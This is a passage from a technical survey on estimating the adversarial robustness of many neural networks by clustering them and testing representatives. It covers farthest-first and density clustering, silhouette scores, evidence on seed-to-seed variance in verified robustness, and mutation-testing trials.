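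The procedure starts from N1 and then picks the farthest network, N18, at a distance of 17. The network now farthest from its nearest representative is N10, which is 9 from N1 and 8 from N18, so *R* is 8. The best possible value is 5, and the procedure never gives an *R* more than twice the best possible.

The example also shows why. N1, N10 and N18 are all at least 8 apart. With any two representatives, at least two of these three networks must share one. Since those two are at least 8 apart, at least one of them must be 4 or more from the representative they share. The best possible *R* is therefore at least 4, so 8 is at most twice the best possible. The same argument works for any *k*, using the *k* chosen representatives and the remaining network farthest from its nearest representative.

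*Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (Wilson, 2026) gives this proof and a case that reaches the limit. The case amounts to choosing one representative for N0, N1 and N2. If the evaluator happens to start with N0, the worst distance is 2, whereas starting with N1 gives 1. Gonzalez's original result concerned the largest distance between any two members of a cluster. Wilson's version uses the distance to the representative, which is more useful here because the evaluator copies results only from representatives.

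The guarantee depends on the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two networks never exceed the sum of their distances to any third network. The disagreement rate satisfies this because, on any input where two networks give different labels, a third must differ from at least one of them. A distance based on attack transfer may not satisfy it, in which case the factor of two no longer holds.

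Farthest-first tends to select networks at the edges of the family, which makes it good at finding outliers but often poor at representing everyone else. With N1 and N18 as representatives, N10 to N13 all fall into N18's cluster and receive its 20%, although they actually score between 60% and 63%. The table compares the results of copying scores under each method:

| Method | Networks tested | Largest distance | Estimated mean (%) | Estimated minimum (%) |
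|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids, *k* = 2 | N1, N12 | 6 | 66.0 | 63 |
| Farthest-first from N1, *k* = 2 | N1, N18 | 8 | 39.1 | 20 |
| k-medoids, *k* = 3 | N1, N12, N18 | 2 | 60.6 | 20 |
| Farthest-first from N1, *k* = 3 | N1, N18, N10 | 3 | 60.1 | 20 |
| Testing every network | All eight | 0 | 59.5 | 20 |

With two tests, the evaluator can get either a tolerable estimate of the mean or the correct minimum, but not both. Farthest-first can also miss the outlier. If it starts from N13, it picks N0 as the farthest network, and the evaluator stops without testing N18. N13 and N0 give the smallest possible *R*, so even an optimal solution to the k-centre problem can leave out the most unusual network.

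Farthest-first is also quick for large families, because it needs only the distances from each chosen representative to the other networks. The 40,000 networks that Boldyrev and colleagues trained have about 800 million pairs, but selecting 100 representatives would take at most 4 million distances. Wilson reduces the work further with a first pass that keeps an item only if it is farther than a distance δ from every item already kept. Running farthest-first on the kept items gives a worst distance of at most twice the best plus δ. On two collections with 1 million and 5 million data points, the first pass kept about 2% of the points and made the selection itself about 50 times faster, while the worst distance rose by 3% to 11%.

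An evaluator who would rather set a maximum distance than a number of clusters can use the first pass alone to choose representatives. With δ = 5, it keeps N0, N10 and N18, and skips N1, N2 and N11 to N13. Every network is then within 5 probes of a representative, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance how many tests this will take.

### Leaving some networks unassigned

All the methods so far put every network in a cluster. Density methods form clusters only where networks lie close together, so they may leave some networks out. The best known is DBSCAN (1996). The evaluator sets a search distance and a minimum count. A network is a core network if at least the minimum count of networks, including itself, lie within the search distance. Core networks within the search distance of one another belong to the same cluster, and any other network within that distance of a core network joins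 its cluster. The rest remain unassigned.

With a search distance of 2 and a minimum count of 3, N0, N1 and N2 are all core networks and form one cluster. N10 to N13 form another. N18 has no neighbours within 2 probes, so it stays unassigned. The two settings largely determine the number of clusters, which the evaluator doesn't set directly. If the search distance is 5, N18 is within reach of N13, a core network, and joins its cluster.

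An unassigned network has no representative, so the evaluator has no result to copy to it. This avoids giving N18 the 63% measured on N12, but it is useful only if the evaluator then tests N18 or reports it as untested. If the evaluator drops N18 and copies the scores of N1 and N12 to the other members of their clusters, the estimated mean is 66.4%, an even worse estimate than before. In a family with few close neighbours, DBSCAN may leave most networks unassigned, and testing them all would leave no savings. Density methods can also form chains like those of single linkage, so two members of a cluster may be far apart.

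### How many clusters

An evaluator cannot choose *k* by minimizing total distance, because the total nearly always falls as *k* rises. In the example, the best totals for one to four clusters are 41, 12, 6 and 4, and the total reaches zero when every network represents itself. A common approach, the elbow method, is to choose the *k* at which the decline levels off, which here could be two or three.

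Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score that doesn't automatically improve with more clusters. For each network *i*, *a*(*i*) is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. The evaluator also computes its average distance to the members of each other cluster, and *b*(*i*) is the smallest of these averages. The silhouette score is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

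A score near 1 means the network is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A score near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative score suggests it is in the wrong cluster. With two clusters, N12 has an average distance of (2 + 1 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 2.5 to its own cluster and 11 to the other, so its score is (11 − 2.5) / 11 = 0.77.

The usual rule is to choose the number of clusters, *k*, with the highest average score over all networks. For the eight networks, the average is 0.77 with two clusters and 0.69 with three, so an evaluator who follows the rule chooses two, tests N1 and N12, and records 63% for N18.

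Much of the difference comes from the convention for scoring a network that is alone in its cluster. When N18 is alone, there are no other members from which to compute *a*(*i*). Rousseeuw gives such a network a score of 0 and acknowledges that the choice is arbitrary. If N18 had scored above about 0.60, three clusters would have had the higher average.

Separating N18 also lowers N13's score from 0.77 to 0.60, because N18 is now N13's nearest other cluster, only 5 probes away. Batool and Hennig (2019) describe this as a general pitfall in *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width*. Merging two neighbouring groups can raise the average score if both are far from everything else, which leaves the evaluator with too few clusters.

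*Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, a comparison of such scores published in 2022, includes a variant that averages the scores within each cluster, then averages those means over all clusters with more than one member. For the eight networks, this variant gives 0.80 for three clusters and 0.79 for two. This reverses the choice, but the difference is too small to inspire much confidence.

The scores of individual networks don't reliably identify outliers either. With two clusters, N18 scores 0.62, slightly higher than N10's 0.61. N18 is far from its own cluster but much farther from the other one, so it still scores fairly well. Its distance of 6 from its representative is a clearer sign that it is an outlier, since no other network is more than 2 from its own.

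An outlier can make the average score high. Rousseeuw gives an example of seven identical objects and one far away from them. With the outlier in its own cluster, the average is 0.88. He warns against accepting a high average without looking at the clusters. The evaluator also can't use the score to decide whether to divide the family at all, since it isn't defined for a single cluster.

When tests are slow, the time available is often a better guide to *k* than the silhouette score. At 10 minutes per input and 100 inputs, each additional representative takes about 17 hours to verify. An evaluator with time to test three representatives gains nothing by testing only two just because two clusters have a higher silhouette score.

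### Which member to test

After forming the clusters, the evaluator can test the medoid, a random member or the member that looks weakest. One cluster contains N10, N11, N12, N13 and N18 and has a true mean of 53.2%.

The medoid is chosen because it is, on average, the closest to the members that will receive its result. If networks that behave alike also have similar robust accuracy, the errors from copying should be small. But a network whose behaviour is typical of its cluster may not have typical robustness. The medoid N12 has the highest robust accuracy of the five, and copying its 63% to the others produces errors of 1, 2, 3 and 43 points. Copying from N10, N11 or N13 would have done slightly better. The medoid is also a poor choice for finding failures, because an outlier is almost never the medoid in a cluster of more than two.

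If the evaluator draws one member at random from each cluster and weights the results by cluster size, the estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions it averages 59.5%, the true mean. But the evaluator draws only once. Four times out of five, N18 is not drawn and the estimate falls between 63.4% and 66.0%. Otherwise it is about 39%. No single draw gives an estimate within three points of the true mean, so a random choice works well for the mean only when there are many clusters or the members of each have similar scores.

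To find the weakest-looking member, the evaluator needs an indicator of robustness that takes little compute, such as accuracy on probes with added noise or the result of a quick attack. If the indicator correctly picks out N18, the full robustness test gives 20%. The evaluator can then report 20% as the minimum for the cluster, but assigning that figure to the other four networks would repeat the mistake in the farthest-first example. If the indicator picks out N13 instead, the evaluator misses N18 and reports a minimum of 60%. Ordinary accuracy would be a risky choice of indicator because it revealed little about the robustness of Le and Cao's networks.

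### Representatives in power grids and advertising

Engineers in other fields have used real systems or detailed simulations to compare ways of choosing representatives. Purvine, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2017) did this for power grids in *Comparative Study of Clustering Techniques for Real-Time Dynamic Model Reduction*. A power company needs to simulate how its own generators respond to a fault, but modelling every generator in neighbouring regions takes too long. The researchers simulated short circuits, recorded how the outside generators moved, chose a few representatives and checked how closely the reduced simulation matched the full one.

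The best method depended on the grid. Singular value decomposition extracts the main patterns of movement and picks the generator closest to each. On a grid with 50 generators, it had an average score of 0.997 out of 1, against 0.874 for k-means. On a grid with 16 generators, k-means came first with 0.931 and singular value decomposition had 0.860. The best method may also differ between families of neural networks, so it makes sense to try several on a small family whose members have all had the robustness test.

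Purvine and colleagues approximated each remaining generator by a weighted combination of all the representatives, rather than copying one representative's result. They fitted the weights to the recorded movements. An evaluator could do something similar with networks, though the weights that best reproduce answers that take little compute to collect might not be best for estimating robust accuracy.

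A closer parallel comes from Meta, which uses a large fleet of neural networks to select and rank advertisements. In *Design Once, Deploy at Scale*, Liu, Landy and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which engineering improvements would help across the fleet without trying each one on every model. They described each model by six attributes: its stage in the selection process, its size, its hardware, the event it predicts, the product it serves and the restrictions on its data. They grouped the models with k-means, using the elbow method to set the number of clusters, and chose the model closest to the centre of each cluster as its representative, which gave about 20 representatives.

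The team tries each improvement on the representatives and rejects it if more than 10% of them get noticeably worse. It also checks the accepted improvements on models outside the representative set. The 10% rule counts every representative equally, so a cluster of five models has as much influence as a cluster of 150.

To check the representatives, Liu and colleagues used 15 improvements as test cases and compared several ways of dividing the fleet. With the division they chose, results on the representatives had a correlation of 0.805 with results on held-out models. That is encouraging, but they chose that division because it had the highest correlation, so the figure probably overstates how well the representatives would predict the effect of new improvements. A high correlation also doesn't mean the gains are equal, since it would be 1 even if every held-out model gained exactly half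 as much as its representative.

The results measure product improvements, mainly in how accurately the models predict clicks and purchases, not robustness to disturbed inputs or attacks. Liu and colleagues also grouped the models by known attributes, not by their answers to probe inputs. About 4.4% of the models performed poorly when engineers moved them to the standard designs developed with the representatives, and the researchers couldn't establish why. Counting these models as having gained nothing lowered the average improvement only from 0.77% to 0.74%, so the average barely reflected the designs' failure on some models.

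## The assumption that networks in one cluster are equally robust

An evaluator who copies a representative's result to the rest of its cluster relies on a short argument:

1. The members of a cluster give nearly the same answers to the probe inputs.
2. Networks that give nearly the same answers to the probe inputs have nearly the same robust accuracy.
3. The representative's robust accuracy is therefore nearly right for every member of its cluster.

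The evaluator can check the first premise with little computation because it involves only the behavioural distances. The second premise concerns robustness scores, which are unknown until the networks are tested. Clustering can't support this premise because the algorithms use only the distances. Whether the premise holds may depend on the family of networks.

### How large the copying error can be

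Let *R*(*f*) be the robust accuracy of network *f*, in per cent, and let *d*(*f*, *g*) be the percentage of probe inputs on which *f* and *g* disagree. A precise version of the second premise is that, for every pair of networks in the family,

$$|R(f)-R(g)|\;\le\;L\cdot d(f,g)$$

The constant *L* is the most that robust accuracy can differ, in points, for each percentage point of disagreement. Every member of a cluster is within the cluster radius ρ of the representative *r*, so the error from copying has a limit:

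$$|R(f)-R(r)|\;\le\;L\cdot\rho$$

With a radius of 3%, a copied score can be wrong by at most 6 points if *L* is 2, but by as much as 60 points if *L* is 20. An evaluator who knows the radius but not *L* therefore can't tell how accurate the copied scores are.

Estimating *L* requires the robustness tests that the evaluator hoped to avoid. Each pair of tested networks gives a ratio, the difference in their robust accuracy divided by the distance between them, and *L* must be at least as large as the largest ratio in the family. An untested pair may have a larger ratio than any tested pair, so a sample gives only a lower bound on *L*.

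In the family of eight networks from N0 to N18, testing all but one network can still give too low an estimate of *L*. Without N18, the largest ratio is 3 points per probe, between N12 at 63% and N13 at 60%, which disagree on one probe. N18 disagrees with N12 on 6 probes, so if *L* were 3, N18's robust accuracy would be at least 63 − 3 × 6 = 45%. It is actually 20%. Testing N18 raises the estimate of *L* to 8, because N13 and N18 are 40 points apart and disagree on only 5 probes.

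Even with the correct *L*, the limit may be too loose to be useful. With N1, N12 and N18 as representatives, the largest radius is 2 probes, so the limit is 16 points, but the largest error is only 3 points.

An evaluator can estimate a family's average if close networks usually have similar scores, but finding the worst member requires the inequality to hold for every pair, with a small *L*. Most of the published evidence concerns tendencies, so it is more useful for estimating averages than for finding the worst member.

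### Identical answers but different robustness

Two networks can agree on every probe and still differ in robustness. For example, two networks might each take a single number as input, with probes at −1 and +1 and a robustness test that allows disturbances of up to 0.5. Network *f* labels every negative number "minus" and every positive number "plus". Network *g* does the same, except that it labels numbers between 1.2 and 1.3 "minus".

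Both networks label −1 "minus" and +1 "plus", so their distance is 0. The robustness test covers every number from −1.5 to −0.5 and every number from 0.5 to 1.5. Network *f* gives a single label throughout each range, so its robust accuracy is 100%. Network *g* passes on the first range but fails on the second, for instance at 1.25, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The inequality would require 50 ≤ *L* × 0, which is false for every *L*.

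Five of the simple on-or-off units described earlier are enough to build *g*. A third probe at 1.25 would expose its fault, but another network could have a fault elsewhere between the probes. For any finite list of probe inputs, some network agrees with *f* on the whole list but fails on an input near one of them.

Adding random noise to the probes helps in this example but hardly at all with images. A random number between 0.5 and 1.5 has a 10% chance of landing in the faulty stretch, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 such numbers lands there. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if a fault covers a tenth of the allowed range in every pixel, a random disturbance hits it on average once in 10<sup>784</sup> tries.

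An evaluator could rule out such faults by proving that the network's output changes slowly. Suppose the score that decides the label can change by at most *K* for each unit of disturbance. If a probe's score is more than *K*ε from the point where the label changes, no disturbance of size ε or less can change the label. But this already proves the network is robust on that probe, so the evaluator doesn't need to test a representative in its place there.

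The counterexample shows that the second premise is not always true. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training produces networks like *g* often enough to matter.

### Images that are hard for several networks

If the same images tend to be fragile for every network in a family, the networks share at least part of their robustness. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues looked for this pattern in 12 MNIST networks of varying depth and width. For each network and image, they used a verifier to find the critical ε, the largest disturbance at which the label provably stays correct. They searched 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399 and allowed up to an hour for each proof. They used 100 training images and 100 test images, leaving out any that the network already mislabelled.

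They ranked the images for each network from most to least fragile and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two networks rank the images identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Across all pairs of networks, the correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. The most similar pair on the training images, at 0.82, had the same number of layers but different widths. The least similar pair had correlations of 0.18 and 0.13. Similar designs generally had higher correlations, which gives some support for grouping networks before testing them.

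The lower average on test images matters more to an evaluator, who wants to know how networks behave on images they haven't seen. For one pair of networks, agreement about which images are fragile fell from 0.74 on training images to 0.27 on test images, so it may come partly from having learned the same examples.

Two highly correlated networks can also differ in robust accuracy. Suppose the critical ε for one network ranges from 0.022 to 0.038, and for a second network it is half as large on every image. The images rank in the same order for both networks, so the correlation is 1. At ε = 0.02, the first network has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second has 0%.

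The more robust of two networks can even become the less robust one as ε grows. At ε = 0.012, one network that Bosman and colleagues studied was robust on 100% of the training images it labelled correctly, and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. Their scores must have been about equal at some ε in between, and an evaluator who tested both only at that ε would have wrongly concluded that either could represent the other. These two networks had the lowest correlation of any pair, so a good behavioural distance might have kept them in separate clusters.

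A smaller experiment gives weak support to the assumption for networks that differ only in seed. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained MNIST networks from five seeds, with and without training against attacks, and measured how far an image had to be moved to change its predicted label. This distance varied less across seeds for a given image than across images for a given seed.

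Small differences between seeds can still produce large differences in robust accuracy, depending on the ε in the test. Suppose the critical ε of every image is lower by a small amount δ in network *g* than in the representative *r*. The error from copying is then

$$R_r(\epsilon)-R_g(\epsilon)=\text{share of images with}\;\;\epsilon\le c_r(x)<\epsilon+\delta$$

where *c<sub>r</sub>*(*x*) is the critical ε of image *x* for the representative. If few images have a critical ε in this narrow range, the copied score is nearly right. If many do, a tiny δ causes a large error. In the network that fell from 93% to 66%, the score dropped by about 1 point for each 0.001 of ε, on average, so a shift of 0.001 would cost about a point.

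The evaluator can look for this problem by testing the representative at a few values of ε above and below the one that matters. If its score falls steeply there, even a very similar network may have a very different score. A gentle slope is reassuring only if the other members differ from the representative by a small, fairly even shift, and the evaluator must test some of them to confirm that.

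### Networks that differ only in their seed

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks. Any two of them disagree on at most 1.2% of the test images, so an evaluator who used these images as probes would almost certainly put all ten in one cluster. Yet their provable robustness differs by up to 83 points, so *L* is at least 83 / 1.2, or about 69 points per percentage point of disagreement. At that value, the evaluator would need a cluster radius of 0.07%, or 7 images in 10,000, to keep the copying error within 5 points.

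The test also used an ε at which the share of images with a proof was falling steeply. The average share fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. Shifting every critical ε by 0.001 would therefore change a network's score by about the standard deviation between seeds, which was 28.9 points at ε = 0.007. The networks may be much more alike than their scores suggest, but an evaluator who copied one network's score to the others would still make large errors.

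Some of the spread may come from the verifier's five-minute limit, since an image without a proof may still be robust. The two networks described above had proofs for 93% and 100% of their images at ε = 0.012, a larger disturbance than any that Le and Cao used on MNIST. The comparison is loose because the designs differ, but it makes unfinished proofs a plausible part of the explanation. An evaluator whose test has a five-minute limit would face the same spread, whatever its cause.

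The choice of images doesn't explain the differences in the networks' scores. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966 at every ε they tried, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other.

A repeat of the experiment used ten networks that decide whether a photograph of the surface of Mars shows frost. The standard deviation between seeds was smaller, from 4.9 to 11.8 points depending on ε, and the correlation between the halves fell as low as 0.31. With only 50 images in each half, the random choice of images can move a score by about 7 points, so many of the differences between these networks may be noise. A test on 50 images is imprecise even for the network tested, and its score can't be expected to be more accurate when copied to another network.

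*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) separated real differences in accuracy between networks from differences caused by a limited test set. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which he estimated would shrink to 0.21 with unlimited test data. The larger model's would shrink only from 2.24 to 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. An evaluator who finds that robustness scores vary within a cluster should make the same separation before blaming the clustering.

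### Networks that differ on unusual inputs

Researchers found the same pattern before anyone measured it with proofs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526.

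The researchers then tried sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. The copies' accuracy on examples like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%. It varied far less on most other kinds of sentence in the same test, so the difference was mostly confined to one weakness that the ordinary sentences had barely tested.

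This result shows that networks in a cluster can look similar because of the probes used to compare them. It didn't come from a robustness test in the sense used here, since nobody disturbed an input or searched for the worst case. A few dozen sentences with the subject and object swapped would have separated the copies with little extra work, but the evaluator would have needed to suspect that weakness in advance.

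The difference also showed up in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 copies. Copies that mostly failed on shared words and copies that did better lay in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings where the error is low, with higher error between them. Grouping the copies by basin gave almost the same split as grouping them by failure. For this family, comparing weights could therefore have predicted a weakness that didn't show in the answers to ordinary sentences, but finding out that the basins mattered required knowing the failures first.

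In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary data but differ elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

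For networks that differ only in seed, the standard deviation gives a direct estimate of the copying error. The typical difference between two randomly chosen members (the root mean square) is √2 times the standard deviation:

| Family | Test | Average score (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Typical copying error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Cao, 10 MNIST networks | Proofs, ε = 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 41 |
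| Le and Cao, 10 Mars networks | Proofs, ε = 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 17 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, 50 ResNet-50 networks | Pixelated images | 19.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, 50 ResNet-50 networks | Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, 30 BiT networks | Changed contrast | 46.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The copying error is large in the first two rows, where a verifier has to rule out every disturbance, but tolerable in the last three, where the test applies a fixed kind of damage to every image. The families and datasets also differ, so the table doesn't prove that worst-case tests cause the larger error. It does show that an *L* measured on one family is a poor estimate for another. The ResNet-50 copies disagree on 16% of ordinary images, far more than the MNIST networks can, but their scores on damaged images are much closer together.

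D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on damaged ones, or between its accuracy on one kind of damage and its accuracy on another. So even if the members of a cluster score similarly on pixelated images, the evaluator can't assume that they will score similarly when the contrast changes.

In a mathematical model of simple networks with random first-layer weights, two networks can have the same ordinary error even though a small input shift chosen to harm the first triples its error and barely affects the second. A different small shift harms the second. An evaluator who spot-checks a cluster therefore has to create a new attack for each network tested, because images made to fool the representative can make the others look safer than they are.

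Another of their examples, from medical genetics, is similar to the argument about clusters. Geneticists who predict a trait from a person's DNA often group variants that tend to occur together and keep one variant from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of representatives. They found that the variants were interchangeable only in the population where the researchers had measured their similarity. The choice made little difference on British patients like those in the training data, but performance varied far more on patients from other backgrounds. A predictor's performance on the British patients was only weakly correlated with its performance on the others, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

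### Differences in design and training

When the networks in a family differ in design, clustering can use those differences, which may themselves affect robustness. Jung and colleagues found a gap in robustness of about 20 points among 408 designs with the same number of parameters, all with exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions. Most of the 20 most robust designs placed the two convolutions in sequence, and none of the 20 had a convolution directly linking the input and output of the repeated block.

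Clustering by the arrangement of the block might therefore work better than clustering by size. How much better is uncertain, because each design's score on an image collection comes from a single trained network. Some of the gap between two designs could be due to the random seed, although chance alone is unlikely to give the top 20 the same arrangement.

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor basis for the clusters. When Jung and colleagues searched for the most accurate design, the designs they found averaged 94.65% accuracy, almost the best in the collection. Under the variant of projected gradient descent that shortens its steps, at ε = 1/255, those designs averaged only 18.7% accuracy, while the most robust design reached 54.0%.

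Jung and colleagues also tested every design on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The rankings for different kinds of damage were mostly unrelated. The researchers tried to predict robustness from the Jacobian, which measures how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. The Jacobian tracked the rankings well for small disturbances but poorly for larger ones, especially under the stronger attacks. This fits the counterexample, where the output near +1 doesn't reveal the fault at 1.2.

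Robustness rankings may also differ between ordinary training and adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) presents a later benchmark of adversarially trained designs. Their ranking was similar across three image collections, so results may carry over between datasets more easily than between training methods. It would be sensible to put networks with different training methods in separate clusters, even if their designs match.

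Jones and colleagues argued in 2022 that adversarially trained networks end up processing images in much the same way, whatever their design or seed. If they were also similarly robust, one of them could represent all the others.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim on networks hardened to different degrees, using three image datasets. On ImageNet, the activations just before the final layer became more alike as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet, most similarity measures showed no such trend. The networks' labels for ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased.

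The hardened networks' lower accuracy on ordinary images may explain part of the drop in agreement, but not all of it. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of the hardened ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, the networks became less accurate but agreed more. They also found that two networks' activations were generally no less similar on images where the networks disagreed than on images where they agreed. An evaluator who clustered networks by their activations could easily overlook such disagreements.

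By contrast, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that hardened classifiers of different designs were sensitive to attack in similar parts of an image, whereas ordinary classifiers showed almost no such similarity. A plain projected gradient descent attack made for one hardened network was also more likely to fool another. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, which compare labels on undisturbed images rather than weaknesses under attack.

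Neither study examined whether the hardened networks had equal robust accuracy. Together, though, their results suggest that disagreement on ordinary images may separate hardened networks that share weaknesses. The evaluator would then form more clusters than necessary and run extra tests, but this wouldn't make a copied score wrong. A copied score is wrong when networks agree on the probes but differ in robustness, as with Le and Cao's seeds.

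### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have tested the whole argument on independently trained classifiers. Such a study would group the classifiers by behaviour, assign each representative's robust accuracy to the rest of its group, and then run the robustness test on every other member to measure the errors.

The closest work, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the activations of many convolutional networks using CKA. The similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which would make it hard to form distinct clusters. A model trained on these comparisons predicted the success of some transferred attacks with an accuracy above 90%, but the results varied between subsets of the data. Predicting whether one network's attacks work on another is also different from predicting how robust the second network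 is against attacks made for it.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes using similarity to choose a subset of networks for testing. Before releasing a network, a company would build attacks on several substitutes, including at least one with high CKA similarity to its own network and at least one with low similarity, and then try those attacks on its own network. Because the company would test the network it plans to release, it wouldn't need to copy a score from one network to another.

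Jung and colleagues have already measured the robust accuracy of all 6,466 designs, so researchers could test the assumption directly without running new attacks. They could run the networks on ordinary images, cluster them by their answers, copy each representative's score to the rest of its cluster, and compare the copied scores with the measured ones. Repeating this for each attack and each ε would show where the assumption holds.

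The copied scores should also beat a simpler method, in which the evaluator tests a few networks at random and assigns their average to all the rest. If robust accuracy in the family has a standard deviation of σ and the evaluator tests *k* networks, the typical error of this method is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{k}}$$

Predicting an untested network's robustness from the mean of ten randomly chosen tests has a typical error of 1.05σ, where σ is the standard deviation of robustness across the family. Copying the result of a randomly chosen member of the same cluster has a typical error of √2 times the standard deviation within the cluster. Clustering is therefore more accurate only if the standard deviation within clusters is below about 0.74σ, at least a quarter less than the family's. A medoid with typical robustness for its cluster would do better than a random member.

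All ten networks in Le and Cao's MNIST family would probably fall into one cluster. Copying one network's robustness score to the others gives a typical error of 41 points. Testing three networks and assigning their average score to the other seven would reduce the error to 33 points.

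## Trials on altered copies of one network

The most complete published trials of copying results between networks come from mutation testing, where the family consists of mutants, slightly altered copies of one trained network. Testing every mutant of a small classifier takes only minutes, so researchers can compare each copied result with the true one, which would rarely be practical with formal verification. But mutation testing measures the quality of a test set rather than the robustness of a network. The trials therefore show how well one kind of result carries over between very similar networks, and robust accuracy may carry over less well.

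### How mutation testing works

The method was first used to test ordinary software. A programmer makes many copies of a program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the same tests on all of them. A copy counts as "killed" if its output differs from the original program's in any test, and the mutation score is the share of copies killed. Tests that miss many of the planted faults would probably miss real ones too.

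*DeepMutation* (2018) adapted the score for image classifiers, because a large test set kills nearly every mutant and the plain share then tells the tester very little. The adapted score counts classes, the labels that the network can choose from. A test image kills class *c* of a mutant if its true label is *c*, the original network labels it correctly and the mutant doesn't. If *K*(*T*, *m*) is the set of classes that test set *T* kills in mutant *m*, *M* is the set of mutants and *C* is the set of classes, then

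$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\sum_{m\in M}|K(T,m)|}{|M|\cdot|C|}$$

Suppose a network has ten classes and three mutants, and the test set kills 10, 7 and 4 of their classes. The true score is 21/30, or 70%. If an evaluator puts the first two mutants in one cluster, tests only the first and copies its result to the second, the estimated score is (10 + 10 + 4)/30, or 80%. The published trials give errors as a percentage of the true score, so this estimate is 14% too high.

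Better test images raise the score without any change to the network, and *DeepMetis* (2021) presents a tool that generates them. The paper also describes a different score, from a tool called DeepCrime. DeepCrime plants faults of increasing severity and compares the range of severities that the test images can detect with the range that the training images can detect. If the scale ends at 99%, and the training images reveal a fault from 10% severity upwards but the test images only from 25%, the score is 0.74/0.89, or 83%.

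*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Liem, 2021) questions whether mutation testing of neural networks still fits the original idea of mutation testing, partly because the planted changes may not resemble real faults. Mutants may also be poor stand-ins for a real family of networks, since retraining or fine-tuning usually changes most of a network's weights at once.

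The class count is also coarse. With 10,000 test images, a mutant needs only one new mistake in each of ten classes to score 10, the same as a mutant that mislabels thousands of images. Two mutants with very different accuracy can have identical results, which makes copying results between mutants easier here than it would be with robust accuracy.

### Clustering mutants by their weights

For their tool DeepMAACC, Lyons and Ghanbari trained eight small classifiers on images of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing. Four had a plain design with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and the other four used LeNet-5, an early convolutional design. The researchers made three mutants (altered copies of the network) for each neuron, one with its weights increased by 10%, one with them set to zero and one with their signs reversed. The hidden layers of each plain network alone give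 450 mutants.

The researchers described each mutant by the number of the altered layer, the position of the altered neuron in that layer, and the neuron's new weights. The similarity of two mutants was 1 divided by the Euclidean distance between their descriptions. An agglomerative algorithm merged clusters while their similarity was at least a set threshold. The researchers then tested one random member of each cluster.

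Lyons (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis*, added two more methods on the same eight classifiers. In the table, a positive error means that the estimated score was too low:

| Method | What it reduces | Time saved (%) | Average score error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant clustering | Mutants tested | 35.31 | 1.96 |
| Random selection | Mutants tested | 54.07 | 1.40 |
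| Neuron clustering | Mutants created | 69.77 | −26.84 |
| Keeping only images the network is unsure about | Test images | 86.23 | 14.10 |

Neuron clustering groups neurons with similar weights and alters each group together, which produces one mutant per group for each type of change. Altering several neurons disturbs the network more than altering one, so the test set kills more classes and the score comes out too high. The error grew with group size. It was much larger for LeNet-5 on MNIST than for any other network, and Lyons and Ghanbari couldn't explain why.

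The 1.96% error for mutant clustering is much lower, but it is an average of positive and negative errors. Two estimates, one 20% too low and the other 16% too high, would average only 2% too low. Lyons and Ghanbari acknowledge that "the deviations cancel out". Their plot of the errors for the LeNet-5 networks runs from −30% to 40%, which suggests that some estimates were off by tens of per cent. The errors varied most at low similarity thresholds, where clusters were large and a random representative could be quite unlike the rest.

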